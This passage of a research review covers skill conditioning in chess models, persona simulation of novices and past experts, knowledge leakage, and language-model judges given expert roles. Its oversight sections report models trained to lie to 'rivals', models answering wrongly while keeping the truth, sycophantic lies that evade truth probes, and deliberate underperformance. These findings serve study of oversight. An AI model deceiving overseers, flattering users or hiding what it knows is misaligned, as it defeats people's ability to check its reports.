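Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie, a model that reads a game much as a language model reads text, with one token for each move. They trained it on 91 million fast games from Lichess and put two extra tokens at the start of each game to give the players' ratings. Few games exist at any exact rating, so they did not have Allie learn a separate token for each one. It learned a weak token for 500 and a strong token for 3000, and they blended the two:

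token for rating k = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A rating of 2500, for example, is represented as 20% weak and 80% strong. These tokens are source labels, like web addresses in pretraining, but they indicate skill directly.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) instead divides players into 11 rating bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The model learns a separate set of numbers for each band, because play may not change linearly with rating. The band affects the attention layers, which combine features of the board, so the model can treat the same position differently for players in different bands. Players rated 2000 and above share one band, so Maia-2 can't be set to grandmaster strength specifically.

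In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) returned to blending for Maia-3, with end points at ratings of 0 and 5000. Maia-3 correctly predicts 57.1% of the moves in a set of human games, compared with 55.9% for the best version of Allie. Maia-3's formula would accept a rating of 4000, but no human player has a rating that high, so the training games include no examples of how such a player would move.

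### How closely play follows the rating

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested Allie in live games on Lichess, telling it to play at each opponent's rating. A model that plays at the requested strength should score 50% against everyone. They also tested the original Maia, a set of nine models, each trained on games by players near one rating, from 1100 to 1900. Each opponent faced the Maia model closest to their own rating. The tests included 7,483 games with 2,412 people. The table shows how strongly each system performed against opponents at the two ends of the rating range, and its average error across the range.

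| System | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Maia | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie with uniform search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Allie matched the rating it was given much more closely than language models match a described level of education. Raising the requested rating by 1,400 points raised its measured strength by about 1,000. But Allie fell well short at the highest ratings, scoring only 11.1% against players rated above 2400. Against 2500-rated players, it did no better than the original Maia, whose strongest model had learned from players rated around 1900. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ in design and training data, but it gives no sign that requesting a rating of 2500 produced stronger play than a model of 1900-rated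 players could.

Allie closed the gap when it used search, which plays out possible continuations, judges the resulting positions and favors moves that lead to good ones. The adaptive version explores more continuations where Allie predicts a person would think longer, but both versions average 50 per move. Allie learned its moves and its judgments of positions only from human games, so those games contained enough information for play at about 2500, given extra computation. The rating token alone was not enough to produce play at that level. Similarly, more reasoning improved the forecasting bots' forecasts while the persona stayed the same.

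Matching a rating on average is also easier than matching it in each position. Maia-2's probability for the best move rose with every step up in rating in only 27% of sampled positions. This is a strict test, and the separate Maia models passed it in about 1% of positions, so training one model on players of all ratings evidently helped.

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) comes closest to persona prompting because it states the rating in ordinary English. Siu and Istead kept a strong chess network fixed and trained additional components to adjust its moves to fit a description of the players. Move probabilities changed fairly smoothly with the stated rating, but at ratings far below any in the training data, the model partly returned to stronger moves, probably because the fixed network still influenced its play. Small changes in wording could also noticeably change the moves. They tested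 the model on recorded positions, not in live games.

### What a low rating changes inside Maia-2

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether Maia-2 blunders at low ratings because it lacks the knowledge to play better at that setting or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. They changed only the rating, which they set to the same value for both players.

They looked for positions where Maia-2 predicts a worse move at low ratings, switches to the engine's best move at some higher rating and never switches back. Of the 2.28 million they found, they kept the 1.15 million in which the move at the lowest rating was a blunder, meaning that it reduced the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They estimated that chance from the engine's evaluation c, in hundredths of a pawn:

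chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

Losing a pawn for nothing in an even position lowers a player's chance of winning from 50% to 41%, a drop just short of a blunder. Losing a knight, worth about three pawns, lowers it to 25%.

Jiao and colleagues then defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Most concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others cover patterns such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rated move dealt with at least one of these concepts that the low-rated move did not.

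Linear probes detected the concepts in Maia-2's activations about equally well at every rating. Their accuracy averaged 96%, compared with 50% for guessing, and for a typical concept it varied by about half a percentage point between ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate when tested at the lowest. When Maia-2 is set to a low rating and its move does not address a threat to its rook, its activations still contain the information that the rook is in danger.

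Jiao and colleagues next tested whether the activations at low ratings could also be used to choose better moves. They froze all of Maia-2 except its output layer, which turns the activations into a choice of move and holds 8.2% of the parameters. For each of the 71 concepts with enough positions, they trained a separate output layer on the engine's best moves and tested it on new positions involving that concept. In another experiment, they left the model's parameters unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder to amplify the internal features most closely associated with the concept. The table shows how often each version chose the best move.

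| Rating given to the model | Maia-2 unchanged | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining the output layer removed most of the difference between ratings. An output layer trained only on activations from the highest rating reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so most of the improvement did not require training on low-rated activations. Amplifying the concept features recovered less, but amplifying randomly chosen features in the same way reached only 16.3%.

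Jiao and colleagues conclude that a lower rating leaves Maia-2's knowledge of these concepts in place and mainly changes how the model uses it. The same seemed true of the small network trained on invented arithmetic. If this holds more widely, a model's performance as a weak player is a poor guide to what it knows. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way.

### What the selected positions leave out

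The choice of positions favors this conclusion, because Maia-2 finds the best move in all of them at its highest rating. The experiment therefore excludes positions where Maia-2 errs at every rating, which are the ones where a better judge would be most useful. The selected kind of position is also fairly uncommon. In a general sample, Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2 made a single, lasting switch to the best move in only about 22% of positions, and the blunder requirement then removed half of Jiao and colleagues' candidates.

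The retrained output layers also had an easier task than Maia-2 does. Each was given only positions where a particular concept was present and the best move dealt with it, so the task did not require identifying which features of the board mattered. That skill may account for much of the difference between strong and weak players. On positions selected for other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the unchanged model in every band except the lowest.

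Another limit is that the concepts describe only the current position, whereas strong players also look ahead. Maia-2 processes the board through a series of layers before the rating enters, so their output can't depend on it. These layers may already compute simple facts, such as whether a piece is under attack, in which case the probes mostly show that later layers don't erase them. Tang and colleagues had found that probes recovered the engine's overall evaluation of a position more accurately at high ratings than at low ones, while their accuracy on simple facts, such as whether a player has two bishops, did not change. A low rating may therefore preserve the facts but weaken the judgment that Maia-2 forms from them.

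Experiments on Maia-3 also suggest that the rating affects more than the final choice of move. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, disabled each of the eight-layer model's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much this changed the score of a given move. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 of a layer for knight forks and about half a layer for forks by other pieces. It also increased by 0.2 to 0.3 of a layer for blunders, even though the model became less likely to play them, so growing confidence in a move can't explain the shift.

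### Adding skill to a model's activations

The models described so far received ratings as an input. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models on 16 million Lichess games written as text, without ratings, and they still learned to estimate the players' skill. A linear probe on the larger model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the same network with random parameters. Predicting a move evidently involves inferring who is playing, much as predicting text involves inferring its author.

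Karvonen then tried to change what the models inferred by adding a skill vector to their activations during play, to make them act as if the players were stronger. The vector is the average activations in 2,000 games between strong players minus the average in 2,000 games between weak players. The models played 5,000 games under each condition against the weakest level of the engine Stockfish, which plays at a rating of roughly 1300. Some games began normally and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the models' scores, with a draw counting as half a win.

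| Model and starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, randomized | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, randomized | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The vector helped only a little in normal games, even though Karvonen reports the best of several settings. From randomized positions, it raised the larger model's score to 2.6 times its original level. Karvonen suggests that random moves resemble those of weak players, so the model then predicts weak moves. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of the randomized games as low-skill. Adding the vector corrects the model's estimate of the players. In normal games there is little to correct, because the training games' average rating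 of 1690 was already above the level at which the model could play.

These results show that the benefit of asking for skill can depend heavily on how much room the model has to improve. The same kind of intervention raised the larger model's score by 3 points when the game looked normal and by 26 when it looked incompetent. Subtracting the vector in normal games lowered the same model's score by 58 points, much as novice roles hurt exam scores more than expert roles helped. If language models behave similarly, an expert prompt should help a base model most when the rest of the text looks careless, and little when it already looks competent.

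### Outplaying the players in the data

A model can also play better than the players in its training data without a label or a skill vector. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included moves and results but no ratings. At test time, they varied the temperature τ, which controls how strongly a model favors its most probable moves. Sampling at temperature τ raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the total to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the model samples moves with the probabilities it learned. At 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% become 82%, 9% and 9%, and near zero the model almost always plays its top choice.

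At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that, in an idealized setting, the first two models could not have done this by sampling at a temperature of 1. Suppose a model perfectly learns the moves of k players, each equally likely to have made any move in the data. Its expected result R is then the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's:

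R(model) = (1/k) × Σᵢ R(playerᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(playerᵢ)

Always playing the most probable move is different because it amounts to taking a vote. Suppose players A, B and C each find the best move in two out of three positions.

| Position | Who finds the best move if their errors differ | Who finds it if they share an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | A and C | A, B and C |
| 3 | A and B | A, B and C |
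| Positions where the most common move is best | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Sampling in proportion to the players' moves gives the best move two thirds of the time in both cases. Voting gives the best move in every position when the players err in different positions, because two players outvote the one who errs. When all three fall for the same trap in position 1, they all vote for the wrong move, and adding more players who fall for it wouldn't help. Voting among overseers who share a misconception would fail in the same way.

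A vote can also discard what a minority knows. Suppose only C sees through the trap, and so finds the best move in all three positions. With ordinary sampling, the model would play C's move in position 1 a third of the time, but at a low temperature it would almost always fall into the trap. A label that identified C as the stronger player could recover the right move. Low temperatures therefore help with slips that differ from person to person, but conditioning on skill is more useful when most people make the same mistake and a few do not.

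When experts' errors are independent, the most common answer can be right even if most of the experts are wrong. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained GPT-2 on text about invented facts from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts. The model's top answer was right more than 80% of the time, because the experts' wrong answers were scattered and the right one was the most common. When answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed near 20%.

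Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, and describe another way a model can do better than any one source. If people write mostly about what they know, the right answer can be the most common one in the training text even when most people would get the question wrong. In their experiments, accuracy approached 100% when enough experts wrote this way, even though each knew at most 10% of the facts. People probably write this way about organic chemistry, but less so about diets, because almost everyone has opinions about them.

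Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that their third model didn't surpass the players it was trained on because those players' moves were less varied. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 agreed with one another more than those rated up to 1000. They argue that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. Their measure of variety leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. Networks of this size may also be unable to play much better than 1500 when they learn from game text alone. Karvonen's larger model was the same size and fell short of the average level of its training games. Training a bigger network on the same three sets of games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

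Low temperatures helped the first model mostly by preventing occasional bad moves. They raised its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move compared with ordinary sampling, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues stress that this kind of improvement removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. Abreu and colleagues did test a small step beyond what any source knew, using questions that required two facts when no single expert knew both. A model was right 34% of the time when it answered directly, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules, and over 60% of the time when it wrote out the intermediate step.

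Zhang, Jacob and colleagues gave the chess model Allie a rating of 2500 and tested it against 2500-rated players. It performed at 2136 when it sampled its moves and at 2260 when it always played its most probable move, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. This closed about a third of the gap to 2500, and only adaptive search closed the rest.

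## Simulating people who know less than the model

When a model playing an expert gives a good answer, it may have predicted what the expert would say or given its own answer in an expert's voice. We can't tell which from the answer alone, because an expert and a well-informed model agree on most questions. A novice and the model disagree much more often, so asking the model to play a novice is a better test of whether the persona description controls which knowledge the model uses.

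A calculation with invented figures shows how much better. Suppose the model's own answers are right 80% of the time, a real expert's answers 85% of the time and a real novice's 30%. Suppose also that the model sometimes answers as the described person would and otherwise gives its own answer.

| How often the model gives its own answer | Simulated expert is right | Simulated novice is right |
|---|---|---|
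| Never | 85% | 30% |
| Half the time | 82.5% | 55% |
| Always | 80% | 80% |

The expert's score differs by 5 points between perfect simulation and no simulation, and the novice's by 50. Novice prompts lower exam scores, but a lower total doesn't show whether the model left out the facts a novice wouldn't know. More recent studies test for knowledge leakage directly by checking whether specific information the simulated person shouldn't have affects their answers.

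### Rating products the persona has never heard of

Market researchers and social scientists now use language models in place of survey respondents. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simulated respondent can rate an item as if they had never heard of it. Ratings have no right answer, so the researchers paired each obscure real item with an invented twin of similar form, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. A respondent who knows neither name should rate the two about equally. The researchers generated 1,158 candidate twins and discarded 697 that at least one tested model claimed to recognize.

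The items came from six fields, including food additives, household chemicals and brands. Of the real items, 88 had a favorable public record and 90 had an unfavorable one. Five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families played people with little knowledge of the item's field. In the main condition, which Lee and colleagues call explicit ignorance, the prompt also stated that the person had never heard of the item.

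Favorable real items still scored 0.324 points higher than their twins on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.243 to 0.407). The difference was positive for all five models, and 72 of the 88 items scored higher than their twins. But when Lee and colleagues gave two of the models the same statement and asked whether the persona knew the real item, the answer was no in all 96 trials for each model. A persona's statements about its own knowledge are therefore a poor check on what influences its ratings.

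Simulated experts who were free to use their knowledge rated favorable items at least 2.8 points above unfavorable ones, so the leak of 0.324 points is comparatively small. Some of it may not reflect knowledge, because a real shopper who had heard of neither name might also prefer the one that sounds more like a real product. The study had no human respondents to compare with.

The unfavorable items help separate these explanations. If real names only sound more familiar, they should score higher whatever their record. Unfavorable real brands and civic organizations did score higher than their twins, by 0.438 points. But unfavorable real household chemicals and food additives, where the question asked about the documented hazard, scored 0.359 points lower. Familiarity would raise those ratings, so the drop is better evidence that the models' knowledge of the hazard affected them, although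 a chemical's name can also sound dangerous. Across all six fields the effects nearly canceled out, leaving a difference of 0.077 that could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues separated the fields after seeing that average, so the pattern needs a new test.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

Forecasts have right answers, which makes leakage easier to measure. Waiting for events to happen is slow, so some researchers test models on past events and tell them to ignore anything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and about 470 Metaculus questions, telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some questions were resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably seen the outcomes, and the others were resolved after the latest cutoff. If the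 instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets.

The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics, probably because elections and wars get so much coverage. The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204, even though it did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions whose outcomes were in neither model's training data.

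More than 98% of the models' written explanations did not mention later events, but information about those events still improved the forecasts. The three models trained to reason had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.086 against 0.064), perhaps because they have memorized more. A simulated expert's explanation could mislead in the same way, by citing evidence that supports the answer but did not produce it.

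### Pupils who lose their misconceptions

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied extended conversations rather than the single answers a model gives in a survey or forecast. Teachers practiced on simulated elementary school pupils, each with a profile listing what they knew and which misconceptions they had to keep. One pupil, Raphael, subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so he thinks that 325 − 74 is 351. When a teacher asked how many apples he would have left after taking 30 from 325, he gave the correct answer, 295, instead of the 315 his method produces.

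The study covers 3,339 pupil utterances from 130 transcripts. The last two columns show the share of profile violations in which the pupil knew too much, and the share in which the pupil noticed a misconception or learned something the profile ruled out.

| Lesson | Utterances | Violations | Knew too much | Noticed an error or learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, grade 1 | 958 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
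| Subtraction, grade 3 | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Identifying a substance, grade 5 | 613 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

The simulated pupils knew too much in about 265 of the 488 violations, or roughly 8 times per 100 utterances. That rate overstates how often this happens in general, because the researchers chose only transcripts that contained a violation. In the addition lesson, fewer than half of the violations involved knowing too much, so the pupils also failed in other ways, such as not knowing things they were supposed to know.

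Xu and colleagues then tested whether the same situations would lead to profile violations again. GPT-5.3-chat, the model that had played Raphael, violated the profile in 61.7% of the subtraction cases when it saw only the teacher's last question, and in 88.3% when it saw the original conversation. That conversation may have contained earlier slips that the model continued, but the rate was still 70.0% when the model generated its own side of the conversation from the start. More capable models generally did better, while more reasoning effort made GPT-5.5 slightly worse in conversation. Exam studies of expert roles mostly use isolated questions, so they can't show whether an expert persona also weakens over the course of a conversation.

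### Base models and human errors

Assistant training may cause some of this leakage because it rewards correct and helpful answers. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions at continuing real conversations. The base models wrote more like the people they replaced. In one task, a traveler with a private list of preferences talks to a travel planner. As the traveler, real people and base models mentioned about one preference per utterance, while instruction-tuned models averaged between 2.8 and 6.6. For example, when asked how it was doing, one instruction-tuned model requested COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

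But Kang and colleagues remark that both kinds of model struggle to "unknow" what they know. They say base models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. They give no measurements, though this is what we would expect if people write mostly about what they know.

One proposal is to add a supervisor model that estimates how likely the simulated person is to know a given fact. If the person probably wouldn't know it, the base model has to try again without that fact. The supervisor would need an accurate picture of who knows what, which is much of what the simulation was supposed to provide.

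*Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities to fit the persona they simulate* takes the opposing view. Both views can be right, because performing worse is easier than performing worse in the way a particular person would. A model can lower its score to a schoolchild's level by making mistakes on any of the questions, but to simulate Raphael it has to give the same wrong answer to 325 − 30 that Raphael would.

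### Recovering the right answer from a model that gives a wrong one

If a model keeps its knowledge while playing someone ignorant, we may be able to extract it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) tests this with 96 models, fine-tuned using 12 datasets to make systematic errors when the name Bob appears in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name is Alice. Alice's prompts represent cases where people can check that the model is answering truthfully, and Bob's represent cases where they can't.

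The researchers trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the model's activations on Alice's prompts, then tested them on Bob's. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

The best probes closed 89% of the gap between Bob's prompts and Alice's, even though the model was giving Bob's wrong answers. A harder test trained the probes on easy questions from Alice's prompts and applied them to hard questions from Bob's. This resembles the problem of the diamond in the vault, where people can label only the scenes they understand. The probes closed 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Probes worked best on the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes tracked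 the model's output instead of the truth.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment on eleven tasks with two models of about 3 billion parameters each. One was a transformer, the usual design for language models, and the other was Mamba, which compresses what it has read into a running summary. When probes were trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, the average AUROC was 0.71 to 0.78 for Mamba and 0.52 to 0.75 for the transformer, depending on the type of probe. One type scored 0.97 on Mamba for the sentiment task but only 0.50 for the task of squaring numbers. Mamba may not have been able to square the numbers, in which case it had no correct answer for the probe to recover.

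### What the probes were reading

On Alice's prompts, the true answer is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe trained only on those prompts could be reading either one, as Mallen and colleagues pointed out. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how much this can matter. In this experiment, the prompt states a secret digit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. Since the correct and prescribed answers are always opposite for rivals, any probe's scores there obey a simple rule:

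AUROC for the true answer + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

After Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play this game, the model lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally prompts scored 0.006 for the truth on rival prompts at the model's last layer, because it was reading the prescribed answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 for the truth, so the information was still there. But training that probe required labeled examples of the model lying, which people can't provide for questions they can't check.

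The ally-trained probes reached 1.000 at earlier layers, which fits how well the middle layers worked in the quirky models. Jayabahu's task is also unusually easy to probe, because the prompt contains the digit and the probe may just be reading a copy of it.

Probes may also fail on the errors that matter most for human oversight. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B worked well on the other four, but could not detect sycophantic lies, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. Base models represented sycophantic lies more like other falsehoods than chat models did. Training a model to be an assistant may therefore make sycophantic lies harder to detect with a general truth probe.

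### Experts who should be wrong

A model that simulates ignorance badly might still simulate expertise well, because playing a novice requires it to hold knowledge back, while playing a modern physicist lets it use all its knowledge. A past expert makes a more direct test, because such a person was highly capable but believed some things that the model represents as false. Charles Darwin would have accepted that light travels through an invisible aether, so a faithful simulation of him should reflect that belief.

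Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play ten historical figures and five general types of people from the past. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each character's answers and measured its activations with a truth probe, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning raised the score by only 0.05 for falsehoods that the character would have believed. When the researchers challenged the model on one of these falsehoods it had stated, replying "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it stood by the claim 14.2% of the time. It often retracted the claim while still speaking in character.

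Giving in to pressure explains some of this, since the model also abandoned about a third of the true statements that its characters would have accepted. But it abandoned the falsehoods far more readily, so its modern knowledge evidently mattered too. The model therefore failed to simulate Darwin, who would presumably have defended the science of his day more often. The behavior is still useful for finding out what the model knows, because one skeptical question often brought out the better answer.

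In such cases, the model expresses its own knowledge, including any errors. An expert persona can be useful if it helps the model express that knowledge, but this would not show that the model had simulated a judge better than itself. To show that, an experiment would need questions on which the expert's answer differs from the model's own best answer, and the model would have to give the expert's answer.

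The model's better knowledge is also sometimes harder to reach. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model more deeply in a character, using a written account of the character's worldview and the model's own descriptions of itself in the role. The model then defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time, and the truth scores of those beliefs rose by 0.124.

A long conversation can have a similar effect without any training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted role-play in which the model praises the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, a factuality probe scored false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones, while its scores for basic science barely changed. The researchers had trained the probe partly on prompts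 that told the model to give opposite answers, so that it would not just track what the model was about to say, but the scores still reversed. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. The information may have survived, since reversed scores still separate true answers from false ones, but anyone who trusted the probe would have picked the wrong answers on that topic.

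## Language-model judges told to be experts

Most of the personas so far answered questions, whereas an overseer mostly judges answers that someone else has written. Language models already do much of this judging. Developers use them to compare models and sometimes to supply the rewards that train them. An expert role that made a language-model judge decide more like a real specialist would come closer to simulating a better overseer than one that raised a model's exam score.

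A judge is an ordinary language model whose prompt contains a question, one or more answers and an instruction. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers. In direct scoring, it rates an answer on a scale, such as 1 to 5. The prompt may also include a reference answer or a list of criteria. Judges tend to favor longer answers. They also tend to favor answers in a particular position, so careful researchers shuffle the order. An expert role usually adds only a sentence or two to this prompt.

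### Agreement and correctness

Researchers often rate a judge by how well it agrees with people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, ranked 54 judges by their correlation with human raters and by Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6.

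Agreement with raters measures a judge's correctness only as far as the raters are right. Suppose a rater picks the better of two answers 80% of the time. A judge that copies this rater, mistakes included, agrees with the rater every time and is right 80% of the time. A second judge is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the rater's. It agrees with the rater only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Anyone choosing a judge by agreement would pick the copier, which is a human simulator in the sense of the diamond example. Specialist raters reduce this problem because they are right more often, but they don't remove it.

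*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured 16 small judges by both correctness and agreement. Phi-4 was the most accurate at deciding whether answers to questions with known solutions were correct, but it ranked ninth on conversations, where judges were measured by agreement with the scores of two much larger models. The two tasks may also have required different skills, but a ranking by agreement clearly can't replace a ranking by correctness.

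### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

Only one published experiment appears to have changed just the judge's role and compared its verdicts with those of real specialists. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians, averaging 9.6 years of experience, chose the better answer to each diet question, and ten clinical psychologists, averaging 15.2 years, did the same for mental health. GPT-4 judged the same pairs with a standard prompt and with one telling it to act as an expert in the field. In a follow-up, ten lay users per field also made the comparisons.

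| People compared with the judge | Agreement, standard prompt | Agreement, expert role | Specialists' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Psychologists | 60% | 64% | 72% |
| Lay users, diet | 80% | 76% | – |
| Lay users, mental health | 80% | 76% | – |

In both fields, the judge agreed more with the specialists and less with the lay users when it was given the role. We would expect this pattern if the role replaced an average rater's standards with an expert's. But with 25 questions, four points is about one question. A single changed verdict in each field, on a question where specialists and lay users disagreed, could produce every change in the table.

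Changes in wording alone can move verdicts by more than that. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge graded the same conversations under two versions of its instructions, which differed mainly in output format and in whether they asked for reasons first. Its verdict changed in 24 of 299 cases, or 8%, with no role involved. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on pairs of instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after allowing for how often a judge contradicts itself on an identical prompt.

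A much larger experiment could separate a role's effect from this noise. Suppose an expert role moves 8% of verdicts toward the specialists and 4% away from them. Researchers would need about 600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this net gain of four percentage points. They would also need a second control, a reworded prompt without a role.

The participants also answered narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was clearer. With the expert role, agreement with dietitians on accuracy rose from 56% to 67%, but agreement on how well the answer suited the individual fell from 56% to 44%. Agreement with psychologists on clarity fell from 70% to 40%. Each of these topics had only about ten questions, so the largest change is about three verdicts.

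The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. GPT-4 often treated the more detailed answer as the clearer one, while the specialists wanted enough detail to be useful but not so much that it would confuse a client. One psychologist preferred a short answer because a longer one might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Another called an answer harmful because it gave a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 tended to repeat details from the answers and miss such problems. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the expert role made the judge favor technical language, which would explain the drop in agreement about clarity.

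A role also can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the example of a judge that has not learned the latest guidelines and so prefers an outdated answer. It recommends letting judges look things up.

A language model may not judge like a specialist even when its prompt includes examples of that specialist's judgments. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) describes judges whose prompts included one legal expert's comments on passages meant to explain court rulings. Most of these judges reached a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 with that expert on whether the passages were sufficient, which researchers conventionally call fair agreement. The test used 30 documents, too few for a reliable estimate, but the comments gave the models far more information about how the expert judges than a job title would.

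The direct evidence on expert roles for judges therefore consists of 50 questions and one model from 2023.

### Roles tested against known answers

Laddha and colleagues avoided relying on fallible raters by using questions with known answers. Their judges decided whether solutions from two other models were correct, on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each setting involved 64,824 judgments, so differences of half a point are unlikely to be chance. The six roles, such as a highly critical academic reviewer, described attitudes and priorities rather than expertise in the question's subject. The table shows the judges' accuracy in some of these roles.

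| Judge | No role | Strict | Lenient | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, immediate verdict | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Phi-4, immediate verdict | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, immediate verdict | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, immediate verdict | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% | 87.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, after reasoning | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 86.5% |

Assigning a role hardly changed the accuracy of the strongest judges, but it made some weaker ones much less accurate. Under the lenient role, which included an instruction to give partial credit, Llama-3.1-8B apparently started accepting wrong answers. The strict role made Phi-4-mini less likely to accept correct ones. Much as with exam questions, a role could lower accuracy far more than it could raise it.

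The one clear improvement is hard to attribute to better judgment. All six roles raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's immediate verdicts, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, including the strict and lenient roles, which are opposites. Some other effect of a longer prompt is a more likely cause. Reasoning made a much bigger difference on one benchmark, WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Qwen3-4B's accuracy as a judge on WinoGrande rose from 71.4% to 94.6% when it could reason before deciding, so it could evidently judge these answers much better than its immediate verdicts suggested.

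These judges also had the correct answer in their prompts, so they mostly had to check whether two answers matched. An expert role could help more when the judge must work out for itself what a good answer is. The experiment shows that a role can make a judge worse, but it is weak evidence about whether a specialist's role could make one better.

### How much experts agree with one another

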